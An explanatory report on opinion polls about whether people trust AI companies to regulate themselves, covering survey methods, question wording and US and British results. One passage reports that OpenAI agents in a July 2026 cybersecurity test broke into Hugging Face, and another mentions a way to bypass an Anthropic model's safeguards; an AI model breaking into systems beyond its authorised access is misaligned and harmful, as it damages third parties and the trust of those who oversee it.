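# What public opinion polls show about trusting AI companies to regulate themselves

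## What the polls ask and how they are made

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Britain have asked people whether they trust AI companies to keep their own technology safe and, if not, who should set the rules. The answers bear on a current policy dispute. By June 2026, the federal proposals circulating in Washington differed on whether government review of the most capable AI models before release should be voluntary or required, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll report from the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Nearly all of these polls find large majorities, but what those majorities support depends on the exact question.

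### Self-regulation, voluntary commitments and binding rules

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and check their own safety rules, and no outside body can compel them. For example, Anthropic itself decided who could use its model Claude Mythos, which can find security holes in common programs and exploit them. In April 2026, it released the model only to partners it had vetted that work on defence, according to the AI Policy Institute.

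A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that a company can break without legal penalty, such as a pledge to let government experts test each new model before release. Binding rules are requirements set in law or by a regulator, with penalties for breaking them. A law that fined companies for releasing powerful models without this testing would make it a binding rule.

Only some voluntary arrangements are self-regulation. The June 2026 poll, whose full wording appears in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), has a "voluntary review" option in which the federal government does the testing and companies may decline to take part. Another question has a "company-led" option in which companies develop their own standards and judge for themselves whether they meet them, which is almost exactly self-regulation.

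### Three questions that get run together

Some questions measure confidence in the companies. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which most respondents filled in online, asked people how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, on a scale from "a great deal" to "none". Other questions are about who should set and enforce the rules. For example, the AI Policy Institute had voters choose between company-led and government-led standards. Others are about whether the rules should be binding, and for this the institute offered a choice between voluntary and required review.

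Press releases often merge distrust of companies with support for regulation. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, puts distrust of tech executives and support for a federal agency in a single bullet point, as if one led to the other.

Someone can distrust AI companies without wanting a federal agency to regulate them. For example, a hypothetical respondent who runs a small accounting firm in Ohio has no confidence in AI companies because a chatbot vendor misled her about what it did with her clients' data. She also opposes a federal AI agency, because she expects it to fill up with former employees of those companies and write rules that only the largest can afford to follow. She wants the right to sue instead. If a pollster offers her company-led or government-led standards, she will pick the one she dislikes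 less or say she is not sure, and neither answer records her view. She does favour binding rules, since a court judgment is binding. But the "required review" option would not suit her, because it makes the federal government the reviewer and so combines the question of whether a rule is binding with the question of who enforces it.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in AI companies and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so at least 26% must have doubted both. The government question doesn't measure support for regulation, because a person may want the government to regulate AI and still expect it to do the job badly.

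### Who runs the polls and who answers them

Pew Research Center is a non-profit funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. It surveys a probability panel, a pool of people it recruits by random selection. According to *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew draws households at random from a postal address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, mails each a letter with a small incentive, and selects the adult with the next birthday. For the February 2026 survey, it drew 5,854 people from the panel, and 5,119 of them (87%) responded. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who never joined the panel and those who later dropped out, was 3%. Although Pew invites people at random, the final sample therefore depends heavily on who is willing to take part.

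YouGov, a commercial firm, sells surveys to clients and also runs its own. Its respondents sign up for an opt-in panel, and the firm then selects and weights them to resemble the population. The AI Policy Institute hired YouGov for its 2023 launch poll. Ipsos, also commercial, operates both opt-in and probability panels, so readers cannot tell from its name which method a poll used. The name also doesn't indicate the client's interest. The Tony Blair Institute, for instance, worked with Ipsos on a survey of British adults for a study of how to build public trust and so speed up AI adoption. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut pays for its own poll, which has traditionally relied on live interviewers calling random telephone numbers.

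*Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) is the fourth wave of a tracker survey that the British government funds through its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research firm Savanta interviewed 4,947 adults online in July and August 2024. It recruited them through Cint, a supplier of online respondents, and filled quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and social grade. Savanta also telephoned 200 people with few or no digital skills, whom an online survey would miss. To qualify, they had to agree with at least three of five statements, such as that they don't tend to use email, or say that they did not do the activity at all.

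The British government has since tried a different design. It wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses for a survey, published in July 2026, that asked about AI use and its perceived risks (DSIT, 2026). About one household in four took part, and the government kept 30,698 responses.

### The AI Policy Institute as a pollster

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) now designs and runs most of its own polling, with opt-in respondents from Cint, the same supplier that Savanta used. AIPI also has an interest in the results. In its 2023 launch statement, staff wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill that role. They also described building relationships with lawmakers through polling and pressing them to act.

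The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) now describes itself on its website as an "independent research organization". Its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying non-profit, the AI Policy Network, according to the same page. In a 2026 funding appeal, AIPI put its income over the previous twelve months at about $2.3 million. Most of that came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000 for AIPI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much work on AI risk. AIPI's 2026 budget was $3.87 million, with about a quarter for polling, research and events.

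None of this makes the data false. AIPI publishes its exact questions and the results by party, so anyone can check a headline against them. In 2023 it also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and AIPI says the results were similar. This is some evidence that AIPI's panel was no more unusual than YouGov's, but it doesn't test the wording, which both surveys shared, or rule out weaknesses common to opt-in panels.

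An advocate's influence is more likely to show in the choice of topics, the description of each option and the figure placed first in the press release. AIPI's toplines, which give the exact questions and full results, are therefore a better guide than its announcements.

### Margin of error

A margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling would usually leave a poll's figure, where "usually" means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people the margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, and it then equals

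1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) press release *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes a June 2024 survey of 1,481 respondents. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points for a survey of that size. AIPI reported 5.0 points, which is the margin for a simple random sample of about 384 people. The gap is much smaller in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), which had 5,023 respondents. The formula gives 1.4 points, and Pew reported 1.6.

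When a sample has too many people of one kind, the pollster weights the results, counting each of those people for less and others for more. In the British tracker, Savanta deliberately interviewed extra people in Northern Ireland, 530 in all, and then weighted them down to 137, so that each counted for about a quarter of a person. It weighted Londoners up, from 491 to 656. Uneven weights correct the balance of the sample but make the overall figure less precise, because it depends more on fewer people.

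Statisticians express that loss of precision as a design effect, the actual sample size divided by the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. Few pollsters publish it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for an AI survey of 1,320 adults, which cuts the effective sample to about 790 and widens the margin of error from 2.7 points to roughly 3.5. The same arithmetic works for other polls, including YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), but the figures in the last column are approximate because the published margins are rounded.

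| Survey | Respondents | Margin by simple formula | Reported margin | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (by YouGov), July 2023 | 1,001 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 880 |
| YouGov, March 2024 | 1,043 | 3.0 | 4 | 600 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,481 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 384 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3,750 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 540 |
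| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 790 |

AIPI's 2024 poll stands out for its implied design effect of almost 3.9. Heavy weighting is the probable cause, but the press release doesn't explain how AIPI calculated the margin of error, so this is unconfirmed. With a margin of 5 points, a 40-point lead is still clear, but a 4-point shift between two such polls could be due to chance alone.

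Opt-in panels have a more serious problem, because the margin-of-error formula assumes that respondents were chosen at random, and members of these panels chose to join. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster measures. AIPI weights by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but these don't capture how comfortable a person is with technology, which could well affect opinions about AI. In the British tracker, 76% of the online sample trusted academic researchers to act in their interest, against 42% of the telephone sample. The gap hints at the size of the problem, though DSIT advises caution with such comparisons because people may answer differently by phone than online. Pew's panel has a milder form of this weakness, since the small share of people who agree to join may differ from everyone else invited.

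### How wording changes the result

A poll's margin of error does not account for the effects of question wording, which Gottfried and colleagues warn can introduce error or bias on top of sampling error.

A forced choice makes respondents pick one of the listed answers. This stops them from approving of everything, but the support each option gets then depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety guardrails, 38% chose the identically worded ban.

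AIPI uses the term "forced choice", but its questions included a "not sure" answer, which a strict forced choice does not have. The option matters because people without an opinion seldom leave a question blank. In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked people how much control they had over whether AI was used in their lives, without offering "not sure", and 1% gave no answer. A companion question asked whether they were comfortable with their degree of control and did offer "not sure", which 21% chose. The questions differ, so this is not a clean experiment, but the gap fits what survey researchers generally expect. Leaving out undecided respondents also increases the leading answer's share. In AIPI's first data-centre question, 57% to 21% becomes 73% to 27% without them.

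Agree/disagree questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they hear. The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) three statements on controlling AI drew 82% to 86% agreement, while its eight other questions on federal oversight drew 59% to 78%. The two sets of questions differ in subject as well as format, so the gap cannot be attributed to acquiescence alone. One of the statements also asked voters for a single answer to two claims, that there "is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Someone who doubts the risk but wants Congress to keep watch has no accurate answer, and the statement comes with no opposing argument. That is hard to reconcile with AIPI's description of its questionnaire as balanced.

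## Confidence in AI companies and in government

### What the 82% figure measures

One of the first widely reported figures on self-regulation came from the AI Policy Institute's launch poll, which YouGov ran in July 2023. In August, the institute announced that 82% of voters "don't trust tech executives to regulate AI". The statement voters had responded to was "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry." *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls by the research group AI Impacts, reports that 82% agreed and 13% disagreed. The other 5% were presumably not sure.

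News reports gave different figures for the minority. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* gave 13%, but Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* gave 18%. The 18% could come from subtracting the majority's percentage from 100, or from another question in the same poll. For that question, voters read brief arguments and then chose between government regulation, which 57% preferred, and industry self-regulation, preferred by 18%.

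The second question is the better guide to what voters wanted because it offered them an alternative. Support for the industry was low on both questions, but the share on the opposing side fell from 82% on the first to 57% on the second, where about a quarter of voters picked neither option. Some voters who agreed that executives can't be trusted were evidently not ready to choose the government instead.

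Acquiescence probably also raised the 82%, because agreeing with the negative statement counted as distrust. Within days of the AIPI poll, Ipsos tested a positive statement about companies that had just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House: "I trust these tech companies to keep their commitment to responsibly develop AI". By AI Impacts' count, 48% agreed and 42% disagreed. The two polls give very different impressions of public opinion that month, but they aren't directly comparable because Ipsos asked about particular companies and promises.

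The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* later put the institute's own statement to 1,053 people from web panels, probably in May 2024. It found that 73% agreed, though only half of them strongly, while 14% disagreed and 12% were not sure. Agreement had fallen and "not sure" answers had risen by almost as much, while disagreement had barely changed. The sample no longer came from YouGov, and that may explain the change just as well as a shift in opinion would.

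The 2023 poll also found that voters favoured a federal agency to regulate AI by more than three to one. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports 56% in support, 14% opposed and 30% unsure. Two months later, Vanderbilt University asked 1,006 adults almost the same question. Its *VPA AI Polling Report* (2023) shows 62% in support and 38% opposed, with no unsure group. If the two samples held the same views, about four-fifths of AIPI's undecided voters would have opposed the agency if they had had to choose. This is only a rough estimate, because one sample was of voters and the other of all adults. But it suggests that the undecided leaned against the idea, and that AIPI's ratio made opposition look weaker than it was.

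### Pew's paired questions

Pew Research Center has the best evidence on how confidence has changed, because it asked its probability panel the same two questions in August 2024 and February 2026. It asked, in random order, how much confidence people had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" and in "the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". The table gives their answers in percent.

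| Confidence in | Survey | A great deal | Quite a bit | Some | Not too much | None | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | August 2024 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 39 | 20 | 8 |
| Companies | February 2026 | 2 | 6 | 25 | 38 | 21 | 6 |
| Government | August 2024 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 41 | 21 | 9 |
| Government | February 2026 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 41 | 26 | 7 |

Pew's headline figures combine the answers "not too much" and "none". The share of people with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both years, while the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62% to 67%. That rise was entirely in the share answering "none".

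Pew asked whether AI companies would behave *responsibly* and whether the government would regulate *effectively*, so the results don't show that Americans trust the companies slightly more than they trust the government. A person could believe that officials mean well and still doubt that they understand the technology.

Other polls also disagree on whether people trust AI companies or the government more. In March 2024, YouGov asked a similar pair of questions and found that 61% had little or no confidence in AI developers and 65% had little or none in the government's ability to regulate, a difference that could be due to chance. Ipsos found more trust in the government in 2023, according to AI Impacts. In that poll, 15% trusted the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, while 27% trusted the federal government to regulate it. Ipsos did not ask whether the government would regulate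 AI "effectively", which may have made it easier for respondents to express trust.

### The parties change places

Large shifts in opposite directions offset each other in the national figures. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the share with little or no confidence by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
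|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. The most likely explanation for the reversal on government is that many people answered with the current administration in mind. Doubt fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats, which is hard to attribute to anything regulators did about AI in eighteen months. If that explanation is right, Pew partly measured approval of whoever is in office, and the figures could reverse after the next change of president.

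Views of companies shifted in the same way, but by less. Democrats and Republicans were equally doubtful in 2024, and by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful. The overall figure stayed at 59% because the two parties' shifts cancelled out. Democrats may have come to associate the industry with the administration, but Pew did not ask respondents why they held their views.

In 2024, Democrats doubted companies a little more than they doubted the government. By 2026, both parties doubted the government more.

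In 2024, Pew also asked AI experts the question about companies, and 55% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This was close to the public's 59%, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't be the main reason for the public's doubts. Experts at universities were more doubtful than those in industry. This could be because people inside companies see safety work that outsiders don't, or because they have a stake in the companies' reputation.

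### Trust in the people who run the companies

Pollsters get more negative answers when they ask about the leaders of AI companies. In September 2026, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said "not so much", 21% said they had some and 3% said they had a lot, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Quinnipiac's 74% and Pew's 59% come from different questions and answer scales, so the gap between them doesn't show that trust fell sharply between February and September. Quinnipiac asked about trust in leaders, while Pew asked about confidence in companies. Quinnipiac also treated "some" as a positive answer, whereas Pew placed it in the middle of a five-point scale and offered "not sure" as well. Only 8% of Pew's respondents had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies, but adding "some" would bring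 the figure to 33%.

The two polls differ most in the share of respondents who chose the most negative answer, which was 45% in Quinnipiac's poll and 21% in Pew's. Respondents may find it easier to reject a few famous executives than an industry that employs many people and makes products they use.

Pew has also asked about technology leaders in general. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that 33% of adults in November 2026 had confidence in them to act in the public's best interests. That was lower than for any other group in the survey, so Americans don't simply distrust everyone equally. The result doesn't separate the heads of AI companies from those who run social networks or online shops, so people may have had any of them in mind.

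### Other countries

People in other countries also doubt companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces results from the Ipsos AI Monitor, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025. In that survey, 48% trusted that companies that use AI would protect their personal data, down from 50% in 2023. This question is narrower than Pew's, and "companies that use AI" includes banks and supermarkets as well as the firms that build the models. In Britain, most people have negative opinions of AI firms, although they think even less of tobacco and gambling companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*.

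Confidence in governments varies far more. In a 17-country study that the accounting firm KPMG published in February 2023, 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, along with 70% in India and 60% in Singapore. The figures were 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants*. The American figure is nearly double the 26% that YouGov found a year later, so KPMG must have used a looser definition of confidence, and its numbers are useful only for comparing countries. Even that comparison needs care, because people in China may hesitate to criticise their government to an interviewer.

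Across the 17 countries, 71% of people in the study thought AI regulation was necessary. Yet in the United States, Japan and Britain, fewer than half had confidence in the government that was supposed to regulate it.

### Distrust of both

Many Americans distrust both AI companies and the government. In a 2023 Ipsos poll, 83% did not trust the companies and 72% did not trust the federal government, so at least 55% trusted neither. Pew's 2026 totals show only that at least 26% distrusted both.

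According to AI Impacts, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, that Americans did not trust Facebook, the White House or Congress to keep society's interests in mind as AI developed. They most trusted scientists, including those who worked in industry.

Low confidence in AI companies doesn't necessarily mean support for regulation, because people can distrust both the companies and the government. Doubts about the government are a reason not to put it in charge of safety, just as doubts about the companies are a reason not to leave safety to them. In Pew's latest figures, more people doubt the government than doubt the companies. Someone who expects bad rules might reasonably prefer no new ones.

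Many people who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI may still want it to do so. In April 2023, Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters about both. When asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI, 35% said "very" and 41% said "somewhat", but 59% had not much or no confidence in the government's ability to do it properly.

Since 76% called regulation important and 59% doubted the government's ability, at least 35% of voters, or about three-fifths of the doubters, must have held both views. The true share could be as high as all of the doubters. However, the 76% includes voters who said "somewhat important", and the 35% who said "very important" might not include any of the doubters.

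More recent polls found similar results. In February and March 2026, 65% of adult citizens, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Pew's finding that 67% lacked confidence in the government dates from the same weeks. The two organisations interviewed different people, but if both samples reflect the country, at least about a third of Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI and also thought it had done too little.

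According to Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans say federal regulation of AI will not go far enough, while 27% say it will go too far. People who expect weak rules have good reason to report low confidence in government, but Pew's question groups them in the same 67% as libertarians, whose complaint is nearly the opposite.

So the objection is valid against careless use of the polls, but it doesn't show that the public opposes regulation. Still, the 27% who fear overreach are a sizeable minority, and some of them probably distrust AI companies too.

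### After the 2026 incidents with AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The polls offer only one clean comparison for judging whether such an event damages trust in the companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, after what Quinnipiac called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March.

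That is evidence against a large swing in general attitudes to AI, but it is weaker evidence about trust in companies. A break-in at a site most people have never used needn't change what they expect from AI at home or at work, even if it makes them think considerably worse of OpenAI.

The timing of the surveys makes it hard to tell whether the incidents changed public trust. Pew asked its paired questions in February, before the break-in. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats identical questions in each wave, but its second wave ran from 16 June to 19 July and so could have captured little of the reaction. Quinnipiac's 74% and Pew's 33% for technology leaders both came after the incident, but neither can be compared with Pew's February figure for companies because the questions differ. If Pew repeats its question about companies, a clear change from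 59% that appeared in both parties would be the first real sign that the incidents had changed people's minds.

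## Who people want to set and enforce the rules

Pew found that more Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI than doubt the companies. But when the American survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June 2026 who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Like the 2023 Fox News poll, these results suggest that people can want the government in charge while doubting its ability.

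### The government or the companies

In the exact wording of Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), respondents could say that the government should have the final say "even if AI companies disagree", or that companies should have it "since they understand the technology better than regulators". Only the answer favouring companies came with a reason, so the wording of the options probably didn't create the government's lead. The order of the questions may have added to that lead, though, because Verasight had already asked how concerned people were about AI-assisted weapons, attacks on hospitals and power grids, and systems that humans can no longer shut down.

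The firm funded its own survey. It recruits some of its panel at random, by post and text message, and the rest through online targeting, so the panel falls between a probability panel and an opt-in one. The reported margin of error is 2.8 points, far smaller than the government's lead.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that nearly equal shares of Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) would give the government the final say. The figure for all adults was 49%, so support must have been lower among adults who are neither.

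Leaving out the "not sure" answers makes these results look very different. The table shows three of the survey's questions with and without them.

| Question | Answer | All adults | Excluding "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | The government | 49% | 75% |
| | AI companies | 16% | 25% |
| Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | The US government | 30% | 68% |
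| | Anthropic | 14% | 32% |
| What are the industry's proposed regulations mainly for? | Benefiting the companies | 43% | 64% |
| | Both equally | 15% | 22% |
| | Protecting the public | 9% | 14% |

The last column assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else, which may be wrong. In the 2023 polls on a federal AI agency, about four-fifths of undecided respondents seemed to lean against it. If Verasight's undecided respondents leaned against the government as strongly, the government's lead would shrink from 49–16 to about 56–44. The four-fifths ratio comes from a different question, so this calculation only illustrates how much the result depends on undecided people.

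Among people who took a side, about three-quarters would give the government the final say, both among adults under 30 and among those aged 50 to 64. The overall shares were 58% for the younger group and 44% for the older group because only 22% of the younger group were unsure, compared with 42% of the older group.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Verasight also asked about a real case. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and DW reported. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Less than a week later, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe.

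Verasight found that 30% of respondents trusted the government more, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. It reported that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, which matches the ratio but leaves out the majority who chose neither. Their lack of opinion is unsurprising, since only 51% of respondents had heard of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and 9% had used it in the previous month.

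Party mattered more on this question than on the general one. Republicans trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, and Democrats also trusted the government more, but by a smaller margin. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, had publicly accused the company of recklessness a few days earlier. Some Republicans may therefore have been backing the administration in a quarrel, without holding a settled view about who should judge AI models. The general question is a better measure of people's views on that issue.

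### Power to block a release

The survey's largest majorities were on questions that offered no "not sure" answer and no rival proposal. Eighty-nine percent of respondents supported outside review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and the same share supported requiring companies to publish their safety-test results. Eighty percent supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk." Support was similar in both parties, with 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans backing the power to block.

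Authority to block a release over a company's objections is close to having the final say, yet the question about blocking produced a figure of 80% and the question about the final say produced 49%. Most of the gap could come from the lack of a "not sure" option in the blocking question, since the 49% becomes 75% when undecided respondents are excluded. The wording probably contributed too, because the blocking question assumed that someone had already found a risk, and companies and the government often disagree about whether there is one.

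The 89% support for outside review also doesn't show who people want to act on the results. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that a model gives useful advice on making a dangerous virus, and the company replies that it has fixed the problem. Someone still has to decide whether the company may release the model. A respondent could want an outside body to test models and the government to make that decision, so support for outside review doesn't imply opposition to government control.

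### Rules that companies propose

AI companies also try to influence the rules by proposing legislation. When Verasight asked about these proposals, 43% of respondents thought they were meant mainly to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public, while 15% saw both motives equally and 33% were unsure. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% saying the proposals were meant mainly to benefit the companies.

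Verasight described this as distrust of companies' "attempts to self-regulate", but a company that asks for a law is asking the government for binding rules. People who suspect the company's motives could even turn against regulation. For example, someone who thinks the largest firms want a licensing law to keep out smaller rivals has a reason to oppose it, even if they have little trust in those firms.

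A randomised experiment in the same survey tested how much naming a proposal's sponsor affects support. Half the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% supported the idea. The other half read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, a prominent left-wing politician, and 64% supported it. A 5-point difference between groups of this size could be due to chance, but among Republicans support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. The questions about safety review and blocking releases named no sponsor, so they don't show how much support the rules would keep if a president or a well-known senator championed them.

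### Independent experts

Americans seem to prefer independent experts to either the companies or the government, although the evidence is more about trust than legal authority. Fathom (2025), which saw an opening for "innovative governance approaches" in its results, found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted tech companies, and 35% trusted the federal government. These figures add up to 141%, which means many people trusted more than one of them.

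Fathom found more trust in companies than in the government, the reverse of Verasight's result. Fathom measured trust in each, while Verasight asked people to choose which of the two should have the final say. Someone could be among Fathom's 50% because she thinks tech companies understand AI, and still want the government to overrule them.

In Anthropic's first survey of the general public, published in June 2026, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. The low figure for companies is more credible because an AI company has little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. Gallup also found that 72% favoured safety testing by experts.

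"Independent experts" is easy to like because both words sound positive and the phrase leaves out arrangements that people might object to. Respondents don't learn who would appoint the experts, who would pay them or whether they could stop a release. Who pays can matter even when the experts are separate from the company. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, credit-rating agencies were separate from the banks whose products they rated, but the banks paid their fees. An independent regulator, unlike a panel of experts, is a public body with legal powers.

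Polls that name specific regulators don't always find a preference for an independent one. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that, across the countries surveyed, people typically preferred government regulation, or regulation shared between government and industry, to either an independent AI regulator or industry self-regulation. Yet in almost all of the countries, a majority endorsed each form, including self-regulation. Many people evidently accept several arrangements, and asking about each one separately can't show which they would give up.

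### What the British government asks

Britain has no single AI regulator. Existing bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom each oversee AI in their own fields, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Creating a new independent regulator would therefore change policy, but the government's surveys don't reliably show whether the public wants one.

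In the fourth wave of its tracker, in summer 2024, DSIT asked people online whether they trusted various organisations to act in their best interest. Academic researchers had the trust of 76%, regulators 67%, the government 38% and social media companies 33%. DSIT also asked which areas the government must manage carefully as AI develops, and 29% put healthcare among their top three. Neither question was about who should set the rules, since the first didn't mention AI safety and the second assumed a role for government.

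British regulators are part of the state, yet far more people trusted them than trusted "the Government". One reason may be that regulators are less closely tied to the party in power. Trust in the government rose from 31% to 38% between the third and fourth waves. Fieldwork for the fourth wave began ten days after Labour replaced the Conservatives in office, so the change of government may explain the rise, though the survey can't confirm this.

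The third wave of DSIT's tracker, in August 2023, covered a narrower question: whether people trusted organisations to use data to benefit society. For big technology companies, 41% did, the same share as for the government, compared with 56% for regulators. The figure for regulators had risen from 51% a year earlier, but the question had begun to include examples of regulators, which may have raised it.

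An experiment in the fourth wave suggests that people care more about which organisations are involved than about the safeguards. DSIT asked respondents to choose between pairs of imaginary data-sharing schemes, which differed in who shared the data, who received it, what they used it for and which safeguard applied. The two organisations accounted for over 70% of the influence on people's choices, and the safeguard for 15%. Involving the NHS made a scheme more attractive, while involving a big technology company put people off most. But the experiment was about personal data, and respondents couldn't reject both schemes. The safeguards were measures such as time limits and openness about who had access, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a regulator with the power to stop a scheme.

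In its newer Public Engagement Survey, sent to randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026, DSIT asked whether government legislation was needed to make AI systems safer. Among respondents, 59% strongly agreed and 21% tended to agree. This is strong support for a law, even allowing for people's tendency to agree with statements. Parliament could give the job of enforcing such a law to a minister, an existing regulator or a new one.

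In the same survey, 60% of respondents trusted government departments to keep personal data safe, compared with 35% for big technology companies, but only 38% trusted ministers or MPs to give accurate information about science and technology. These are different tasks, so the figures don't directly compare trust in departments with trust in politicians. They do show why a poll that asks about "the government" can leave it unclear which of the two people have in mind.

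### British surveys that ask who should be responsible

In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. Fifty-eight percent chose an independent regulator, and the same share chose the companies developing AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Respondents could clearly choose more than one answer, and at least 16% must have chosen both. The survey drew 3,513 people from a probability panel run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), and 62% of those invited took part.

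NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* lists the 58% for a regulator among its key findings but omits the equal figure for companies. Someone reading only those findings could easily conclude that the public preferred a regulator to the companies.

The 58% for companies doesn't show support for self-regulation either, because the question doesn't separate being responsible from being in charge. Some respondents may have meant that AI companies should take care and accept the blame when something goes wrong, while others may have wanted them to be in charge. A car maker, for example, is responsible for fitting brakes that work, but few people would infer that it should write the safety standard or decide whether its own cars pass. People aged 18 to 44 chose companies more often than a regulator, while those over 55 did the opposite.

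A separate question covered four powers: stopping the use of a harmful product, monitoring risks, developing safety standards and obtaining safety information from developers. Over 75% said it was "very important" for the government or independent regulators to have such powers, rather than private companies alone, and 88% thought it important for them to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question grouped the government with independent regulators, so the answers don't show which people preferred. People who wanted companies and a regulator to share the work could also agree, because the alternative was "private companies alone".

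People in Northern Ireland were the most likely in the United Kingdom to want an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement to be responsible, at 48%, compared with 30% in England and 32% in both Scotland and Wales. The samples outside England were small, however, and the institutes did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

### Political outlook

In *British Social Attitudes 42*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) used the same survey to compare people with different political outlooks. They ranked respondents from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian, then compared the thirds nearest each end of each scale. Respondents could choose several answers to a question about what would make them more comfortable with AI.

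| Would make them more comfortable with AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance that a government regulator finds the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |
| Laws that prohibit certain uses and guide all use of AI | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |

In every group, laws reassured more people than a government regulator's approval did, by 13 to 19 percentage points. People may trust a legal ban more than an official's judgment, although the option about laws was also broader.

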